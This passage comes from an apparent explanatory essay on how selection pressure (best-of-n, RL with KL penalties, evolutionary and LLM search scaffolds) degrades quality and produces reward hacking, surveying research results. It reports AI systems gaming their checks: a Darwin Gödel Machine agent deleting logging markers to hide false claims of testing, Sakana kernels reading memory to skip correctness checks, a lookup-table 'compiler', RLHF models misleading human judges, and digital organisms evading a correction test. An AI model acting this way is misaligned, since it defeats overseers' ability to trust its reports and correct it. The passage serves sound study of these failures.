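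Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every explanation a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that imitates a safe person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit all the data from before the event equally well. If the second is k bits longer, the predictor gives it at least 2⁻ᵏ times as much weight as the first. More training data helps extremely slowly, because it rules out as triggers only events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring.

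This result is less alarming for someone choosing among a few samples. The extra program has to describe the new event, the reward and a method of searching for the best actions. Even a very compact program would probably take hundreds of bits, while choosing the best of 1,000 samples supplies about 10. The result matters more for processes that can accumulate hundreds of bits of selection. It also concerns an ideal that no computer can run, though Cohen and colleagues think that a failure of such careful reasoning should make people wary of systems that get closer to it.

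One proposal is a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the dangerous dose at one in 100, one in 1,000 and zero, the predictor uses zero, so selecting among its outputs can never produce that dose. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the predictor asks a human for help with the remaining probability. This would fix the problem of unknown p as long as one of the plausible models was accurate, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a predictor.

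### Selecting again and again

The limit of np applies to one round of selection. Over successive rounds the bits add up, as they did for the search scaffold that rewrote a slow program. A hundred rounds of best-of-10 take the same 1,000 draws as one round of best-of-1,000, but they can raise a probability by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ (about 332 bits) rather than 1,000 (about 10 bits). The limit for those hundred rounds constrains the probability of the finished product only if its p is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

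Suppose a model is writing a report of 100 paragraphs, and one draft in ten of any paragraph is slightly misleading. With no selection, about ten paragraphs will be misleading. The chance that at least half will be is less than 10⁻²³, so in practice the model never writes such a report. Now suppose someone draws ten drafts of each paragraph and keeps the most persuasive, and the misleading drafts are always more persuasive. About 65 paragraphs will be misleading, and the chance that at least half will be is over 99.9%, even though none of the drafts she kept was unusual for the model.

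She could avoid this by sampling ten complete reports and keeping the most persuasive. No report can become more than ten times as likely as before, so a report with half its paragraphs slanted remains practically impossible. But selecting only once, at the end, gives her much less control over the report's quality, so people are tempted to select at every step.

Quantilizers have the same weakness. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 10% at each of 100 steps allows the same factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The guarantee holds if the quantilizer ranks whole plans and picks one, but then it cannot select again if something unexpected happens partway through.

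### Harmless outputs that add up

The calculation also assumes that someone can judge whether each output is harmful on its own. Suppose a courier firm has 500 vans, and its route program imitates taxi drivers, one in 100 of whom would cut through a narrow street past a school. If the program sampled one route per van, about five vans would use the street. Instead, it samples 1,000 routes for each van and keeps the fastest. The short cut is almost certainly among them, and if it is the fastest, all 500 vans take it. Together they jam the street, even though no single route is harmful and p is therefore zero by the definition used so far.

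Harmful outputs also add up when a system has many users. Even if the chance of a harmful output is at most one in a million per request, a service that uses best-of-1,000 on a million requests a day could return one harmful output a day on average. The unselected model would return one about every three years.

### Training on the selected outputs

Sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the next person to use it starts from the same base distribution. This protection disappears if developers train the model on the outputs they selected.

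Suppose a model cheats in one output out of a million, and selection always favours a cheating output over an honest one. Best-of-1,000 then returns a cheating output 0.1% of the time. If developers train a second model to reproduce these winners exactly, it will cheat in 0.1% of its outputs, and best-of-1,000 from that model will return a cheating output 63% of the time. A third model trained to reproduce those winners will cheat in 63% of its outputs. Even a single output from the third model reflects two rounds of selection, though the person who samples it might think she is not optimising for anything.

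Reinforcement learning repeats this sort of step many times. To keep the new model close to the original, developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between them. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to produce each output than the original. A small KL divergence limits only this average, whereas best-of-n limits how much likelier each output can become.

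Cohen and colleagues tested how much such a limit prevents. They trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in conversation with another copy of Mixtral as the student. They rewarded the teacher whenever a separate program judged the student's reply positive in tone. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

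With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so a great many fitted into one conversation. The 10-nat teacher was less reliably silent, but it used most of its 10 nats trying to be. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85%.

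The teacher used most of its allowed divergence from the original model when it first went silent. Once it had said nothing a few times, the original model would also have predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence over a whole conversation, rather than the average per token (a word or part of a word). When they made the conversations longer without raising the allowed total, the average per token fell, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often.

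The experiment shows that 29 bits of optimisation, applied early in a conversation, can make a model that imitates human teachers behave as hardly any human teacher would. But a silent teacher is not dangerous, and the trick depended on how one program happened to score an empty reply. The experiment also does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence would be simple whatever reward it received.

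## How quality changes as selection gets stronger

Researchers can test part of the dispute over whether optimisation is safer when it happens outside the model's training. If it stays dangerous there, selecting outputs more strongly by an imperfect evaluator's scores should eventually make the outputs worse, even when nobody trains the model on those scores. If moving optimisation out of training helps, the decline should come late, stay small, or not appear at the amounts of selection people use.

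### The 2022 experiment

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are evaluators trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing whether selecting answers by such a model's score helps would normally require people to judge a great many answers, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its judgements as correct by definition. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

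They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

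Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, this depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from giving every possible output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The winner of n draws lands at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws can be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winners, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

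At n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). This is less than the 10-bit limit for the most favoured output because the KL divergence is an average over outputs. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 raises the KL divergence only to about 10 nats.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the average score of the original model:

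- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how fast the score climbs at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the gain falls to zero at twice the peak's distance d, which is four times its KL divergence. Since KL grows with the logarithm of n, the gain is gone by about 740 draws if the best n is 10, but only by about 5 million if the best n is 100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000 draws.

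Larger proxies gave better results and a smaller β. More training data generally did too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

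### The same optimisation in training and in selection

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and the same damage. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL, because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, which increases the divergence without adding optimisation. Best-of-n's greater damage per nat therefore may not mean that it is more dangerous.

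At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Moving the optimisation out of training therefore did not prevent the decline. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), similarly concludes that picking the top-scoring answer can make reward hacking worse when the reward model is flawed.

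Moving optimisation from training to output selection does limit how far it is likely to go. Each doubling of n, the number of samples, doubles the compute needed for sampling but adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A developer can therefore go far past the peak in quality by training for too long, while going that far with best-of-n may take millions of samples.

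The setup leaves some doubt about how well the results carry over to people. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture, so their mistakes may have been correlated in ways that a person's and a reward model's are not. The experiment also cannot detect cases where the gold model is wrong about what people want.

### Where the curve turns

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that the average true quality of best-of-n outputs changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

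A small example shows how the second of these shapes comes about. Suppose an output's true quality equals its percentile in the evaluator's ranking, except that the outputs at the very top are exploits worth nothing. The average quality of the winner is then:

| Draws (n) | Top 5% worthless | Top 0.1% worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
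| 100 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

More draws improve quality until the winner comes from the worthless region too often. The best n is 4 in the first column and 31 in the second. It rises only about eightfold when exploits are 50 times rarer, because quality is already close to its maximum by then and more draws add little.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case with 60,000 real outputs from a small language model. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring outputs, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, a well-tuned softer selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onwards. They also trained small reward models on preference labels from another reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and used them to select from 12,600 answers to each of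 800 questions. With some of these reward models, the true reward first rose and then fell as selection got stronger. Others conflicted with the true reward throughout, so it was best not to select at all.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad the decline can get for a given evaluator. Let ε be the evaluator's typical error (the root of its average squared error on ordinary outputs), and let C measure how rarely the model gives the kind of answer we want. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a good answer by at most about

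C/n + ε√n.

More draws shrink the first term, because they are more likely to include a good answer, but they also increase the second, because they are more likely to include an answer that the evaluator badly overrates. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator is exactly right except on one output in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. Its typical error is only 0.01, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. But 10,000 draws include such an output 63% of the time, and selection then picks it unless a correctly scored answer also has a perfect score. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n really does lose about as much as the second term allows.

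They then tested real evaluators on several sets of questions. Four reward models picked the best of 8,192 answers to each question, all drawn from a small model called Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems, MATH is a harder set, and the MMLU questions here cover maths and chemistry.

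| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the others, so the fall on MMLU may be due to chance. The fall on GSM8K is not, and it followed an initial rise in accuracy with the same evaluator. With the two strongest evaluators, every score was still well above the starting point after 13 bits of selection, though some may have been higher at a smaller n. Quality can therefore decline under selection even without training the model, but a moderately good evaluator can still be very useful after thousands of draws.

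### Light and heavy tails

The quality of an evaluator's top-ranked candidate depends on the tail of its errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. The average error is a poor guide to this. In a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values are rare enough to ignore, while in a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth, they are rare but enormous.

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error independent of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point.

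If the error follows the same bell curve as quality, then on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average score of 4.6 points and an average quality of 2.3. For the highest-scoring of a million, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. The score overstates quality, as the optimiser's curse predicts, but quality still rises as selection gets stronger.

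Now suppose the error is larger than x points with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 10 points once in 100 outputs and 1,000 points once in a million. Among 1,000 outputs, the largest error is typically around 30 points or more. An output with an error that large is selected whatever its quality, so the average quality of the selected output is only about 0.1. With a million outputs, it is practically zero, the same as for an output picked at random.

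Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results of this kind for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value. With heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this complete loss of benefit, not to a disaster. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of actual reward models looked light, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

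In the heavy-tailed example, quality falls back to average but no further. For selection to do worse than a random draw, bad outputs have to be more likely to get the big errors. Gao and colleagues argue that bell-curve noise unrelated to quality could not have made the gold score fall in their data, so they mainly blame answers unlike any the proxy had seen in training. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

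A paper from this month looks directly at which outputs get the extreme scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. At small n, the side with the higher average score usually wins. At large n, the side whose scores are more spread out wins, because it produces more extreme scores. If both sides follow bell curves, and wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the wrong side catches up at roughly

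n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation of the correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers average two points more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 3,000, but if it is 2, n* is only about 7. The estimate is rough, especially for small n, but it shows how much the safe amount of selection can depend on a detail that few people would think to measure.

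Light tails alone do not prevent a decline in quality, because bell curves are light-tailed and can still produce one. Heavy tails do not guarantee a decline either, since best-of-n keeps improving if the extreme scores belong to correct answers. Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. In their reported results, correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread, a pattern that makes quality rise and then fall as selection gets stronger.

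### Ways to stop the decline

One remedy is to stop at the peak, which requires knowing where it is. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best n using a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. Both uses require some true scores, which might come from people or from an evaluator that is impractical to use every time.

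Yano and colleagues try to find the peak without knowing which answers are correct. Their program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the program estimates n* and stops drawing once it has passed that number, but never before 32 draws. With a reward model particularly prone to the problem, this saved computing power and improved accuracy where quality would have fallen. Stopping early did not improve accuracy where quality was still rising. The method works only if the evaluator gives correct answers higher scores on average, so it would not help with an evaluator that consistently scores wrong answers higher.

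Other corrections limit how much selection can favour any one output. Huang and colleagues propose one called inference-time pessimism. Outputs that score below a threshold are never selected, and above it the chance of selection grows in proportion to the excess. With scores between 0 and 1 and a setting β, no output can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however many draws there are. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit. On GSM8K with the weakest evaluator, inference-time pessimism turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest evaluator, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-n. Many of the differences across the tests were too small to be sure of.

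*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that such limits are too conservative because they also reject unusual answers that are better. It applies pessimism through a different correction, called caution. It reports that accuracy on GSM8K then keeps improving as more answers are drawn, whereas accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend plain best-of-n. They argue that the earlier theory was wrong to measure an evaluator by its average squared error, because multiplying all its scores by ten changes that error but not which output wins. They suggest counting how often the evaluator prefers the worse of two ordinary outputs, and judging a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output beats one from the original model. By that standard, best-of-n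 with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be. Block also worked on the 2025 paper, whose more complicated method mostly did no better in practice than a well-tuned best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block still find that too large an n leads to reward hacking, and they propose a variant whose performance provably does not decay. They disagree with the earlier paper about how well best-of-n can perform at its peak. Neither paper claims that more selection is always better. Somebody has to choose n, or a setting such as β, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular question.

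### Evaluators that only pass or fail

Programmers often use evaluators that give only a pass or a fail, such as unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. A simple plan is then to keep drawing programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain that people found this attractive because earlier work had shown that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer keeps growing as the number of draws increases. But in fields without perfect checkers, some wrong answers also pass the tests.

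Suppose a model answers correctly with probability c, and the test passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability

c / [c + (1 − c)f],

and n does not appear in this formula. If the model is right 10% of the time and the test passes 5% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is correct 69% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that falls to 17%. The weaker model cannot make up the difference with more draws, because extra draws only make it more certain that something will pass.

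Accepted answers can still get worse on average when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving half the problems on each draw and cannot solve the other half, and the test passes 1% of wrong answers. With one draw per problem, 97% of the accepted answers are correct. With up to 100 draws, nearly every easy problem has an accepted answer, but so do 63% of the impossible ones, and only about 61% of accepted answers are correct. The extra draws produce more correct answers overall, so they may be worthwhile for a programmer who checks everything again, but may not be for one who installs whatever passes.

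A more recent paper, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), studies selection by a pass/fail test followed by a score. For each of 714 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the researchers drew 256 responses. A safety filter removed the responses it judged unsafe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring response from the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen response was actually unsafe.

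When Wachi and colleagues selected responses with a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. For most of the unsafe choices at 256 draws, the filter had also let through safe responses, but an unsafe one scored higher. Cases where only unsafe responses had passed made up just 1.6 of the 13.4 percentage points. With the same responses and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, more selection lowered the unsafe share to 6.8%.

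This is direct evidence on Armstrong's claim that a search optimises against all its filters together. Selecting on a score unrelated to safety can undo some of a safety filter's effect by favouring the failures that get through. It can also disfavour those failures, and examining the filter alone is not enough to predict which will happen. Limiting selection is not always safer either. In the Skywork test, a pessimistic rule like that of Huang and colleagues chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than plain selection did.

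### Human judges

People can be the imperfect evaluator too. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the training, the rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks. The researchers had not asked the model to deceive anyone. For at least part of the study, they trained it against a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which rewarded whatever voters tended to like.

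This experiment changed the model, so it does not show that selection alone would have the same effect. But the cause of the problem would be the same. If some wrong answers convince people more than the right ones do, selecting for convincing answers will favour those wrong answers wherever the selection takes place.

Later work on best-of-n mostly leaves this question open because it replaces the human judge. Huang and colleagues and Yano and colleagues use problems with known answers, while Khalaf and colleagues treat another reward model's scores as the true quality. The win rate that Sriraman and Block recommend is even less suited to finding this fault. People or a strong language model usually decide each win by comparing two responses, so a wrong answer that fools the judge counts as a win, and a method can be optimal by this measure while still producing answers that mislead people.

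### Worse outputs and catastrophes

The drops in quality in these experiments were not catastrophic. In the worst result from Huang and colleagues' tests, a model solved somewhat fewer school maths problems than it would have without selection. A falling gold score means only that one reward model's scores are moving further from another's. The unsafe responses in the filter experiment are closer to real harm, but the procedure already returned them 9.1% of the time with a single draw.

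A decline in quality becomes a disaster only if the model is likely enough to write outputs that score well and would do enormous damage if someone acted on them. No answer to a school maths problem could do that much damage. The limit of np on what selection can add still holds for the worst harms, and nothing in these experiments contradicts it.

These results help put numbers on "strong enough", the weakest point in the case that danger follows the search. Selecting from a few thousand draws can do more harm than good with a poor evaluator, but still leave a large improvement with a better one. People can therefore measure the strength at which selection becomes harmful for a given model, evaluator and task, but they cannot assume it will stay the same when any of these changes.

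Two features of the experiments may make selection look safer than it will be. Gao and colleagues say their models were not capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are. The best-of-n experiments also drew each candidate independently, without using earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect that steering each new attempt towards high scores would amplify an evaluator's mistakes more, but they did not test this.

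## What search scaffolds have found in practice

Unlike the best-of-n experiments, a search scaffold builds each round on the winners of the last. Programmers ran searches like this long before language models existed. Their experience helps answer whether a fixed search program finds unintended solutions when no part of it has them as a goal, and whether people can prevent such solutions by repairing the evaluator.

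### Selection among random changes

In digital evolution, a program keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, scores the copies and repeats. No part of the program reasons about which changes to make. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who ran such searches.

One story is about GenProg, which repairs programs. Its user writes a set of tests, and GenProg favours candidates that pass more of them. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when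 it ran. The scoring code then had nothing to compare and gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

A correct repair of the sorting program would also have earned full marks. But there are probably far more ways to break the program so that it returns an empty list than to fix it, so random changes are likely to produce an empty list first, even if no part of GenProg favours cheating.

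Charles Ofria's experiment is more relevant to resistance to correction. He studied digital organisms, pieces of code that copied themselves and competed for resources. He wanted to stop their replication rate from improving so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

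The test eliminated mutants that replicated faster everywhere, but those that did so only outside the test survived and left more copies. Selection therefore defeated the researcher's attempt at correction, even though no organism had an aim or needed to know it was being tested. This was possible because the population kept running, met the same test repeatedly, and gained by getting past it. The courier's route program prints one route and halts, so it has no such opportunity.

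These stories show that selection can be enough to produce unintended solutions, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of 90 submitted anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and no one submitted searches that went as planned.

### AlphaEvolve and forgiving verification code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve replaces random changes with changes written by a language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object that maximises or minimises some quantity. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

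The loop works like this:

1. A person supplies an evaluator, a few simple starting programs and some advice for the model.
2. The scaffold picks some of the better-scoring programs and shows them to the model.
3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the basis of the next round, and the scaffold goes back to the second step.

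For most problems, the programs were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and was scored on that object. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that didn't involve a language model. The number of answers the model gave greatly understates how much selection took place.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in a problem's setup instead of finding genuine solutions. This happened on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays as large as possible. Other mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, but AlphaEvolve kept producing highly irregular functions that scored higher because of the way the evaluator estimated integrals.

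For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the average of a function between 0 and 1 by sampling it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so the evaluator's estimate is 1. But the function falls to −1 halfway between neighbouring points, and its true average is 0. A check that the function never goes below zero would wrongly pass if it used the same points.

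Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed length. If you graph the overlap between a step function and a shifted copy of itself against the size of the shift, you get straight segments, so the lowest value always occurs where two segments meet or at an end. A computer can check all of these points, so it can't miss a dip. This fix keeps the same goal but restricts the candidates to functions that the evaluator can measure exactly.

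Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, wrote in a blog post, reposted as neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. One problem was to find a polygon in which each corner is exactly the same distance from several others. The evaluator at first accepted distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the differences were too small to register. Tao's remedies were to calculate exactly, or to track the largest possible error and score each candidate by its worst case.

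Rounding errors are not always a problem. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to fit as many spheres as possible, without overlaps, around a central sphere of the same size in spaces of up to 11 dimensions. The evaluator added up the overlaps. If the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the mathematicians could prove that a slightly adjusted arrangement had none. AlphaEvolve found a valid arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

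For one construction, the team also used other AI systems to write a proof and translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary. For a harder version of the problem, the mathematicians had to check the proof themselves.

Evaluators are unusually easy to repair in mathematics, because the goal has an exact statement and people can check the evaluator against it. If a theorem limits the possible scores, an impossible score also quickly reveals an exploit. People who want a fast program or a helpful assistant often have neither an exact statement of the goal nor a proven limit on the score.

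### Candidates that interfere with the evaluation

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search scaffold for speeding up kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip. Language models rewrote the kernels, and an evaluator checked whether the new versions gave the right output and measured how fast they ran. Sakana claimed that some were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outside programmers tried the published kernels and found that some of those with impressive speedups did not work. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the correctness check.

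A test of this type usually runs a trusted kernel to get the right answer and then compares the new kernel's answer with it. If the right answer is still in the chip's memory, a new kernel can return the contents of that memory without calculating anything. It will appear correct and extremely fast, so an evaluator that ranks kernels by speed will rank it above any kernel that does the calculation.

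Sakana AI later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* says that existing kernel benchmarks have "exploitable loopholes" and test kernels under too few conditions. The new benchmark uses more varied conditions, and language models help filter out incorrect kernels during the search. Sakana reports that its kernels still beat the standard ones in practical applications. This is encouraging, but the company also reported success the first time, and outsiders found the problem.

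Some systems also search for improvements to the scaffold around a model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. In each round, the outer loop picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

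The agents could not change the outer loop, and the language model's weights stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another set, Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to correct a fault in which agents sometimes claimed to have tested their code when they had not. They scored agents on avoiding this, using markers in the agents' logs to recognise genuine tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker could no longer detect false claims, so it reported none.

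The deleted text files in the GenProg experiment had a similar effect. In both cases, a candidate could change something the evaluator relied on. A candidate that can do this can defeat even a good measure of sorting or honesty, so the remedy is to keep the evidence where candidates cannot write to it. Programmers routinely do this with separate accounts and permissions, though they have to think of every file and piece of memory that matters.

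### How often searches exploit their tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the company Weco AI, measured how common unintended solutions are, which individual cases cannot show. It gave each task a public score, which the search had access to, and a private score closer to what a user would want.

The study covered 43 kernel tasks and ten problems in subjects such as scheduling and packing. For the kernels, the public score measured how fast the kernel ran by itself, and the private score measured how fast whole models trained when they used it. For the other problems, the public score came from a small set of test cases and the private score from the full set. Three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each ran inside the same search scaffold for 100 steps, three times per task. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking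 if it improved the public score but not the private one. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the other runs.

Those rates include a lot besides cheating. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of a model's training time. Making the kernel twice as fast shortens training by 0.5%, which ordinary measurement variation could easily hide, and the study would then count a real improvement as reward hacking. It would also count a scheduling program that fits the public cases slightly too well. Some runs did contain exploits, such as switching off calculations that training needs, but the percentages do not show how many.

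On the kernel tasks, the gap between public and private success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This fits the expectation that longer searches find more unintended solutions. But longer searches also give more runs a chance to improve the public score, which would widen the gap even if the share of false improvements stayed the same. The gap can also widen without private scores falling.

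The researchers also tested a remedy they call retrospection, which shows the model the history of the search and asks whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If the model says yes, later prompts include the warning. These are the rates of reward hacking, averaged over the three models:

| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel tasks (%) | Other problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
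| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so the improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Reviewing the search after each improvement also helped with kernels but seemed to make results worse on the other problems. In every version, the scaffold still selected candidates by their public score, so the model's criticism could influence which candidates it wrote but not how the evaluator ranked them.

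*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, gives a clearer example of an exploit being selected. The team asked coding agents to build 30 large programs. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests of whether those features worked together. One task was to write a compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions for a computer.

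During one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked them up. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search scaffold kept it over the genuine compiler.

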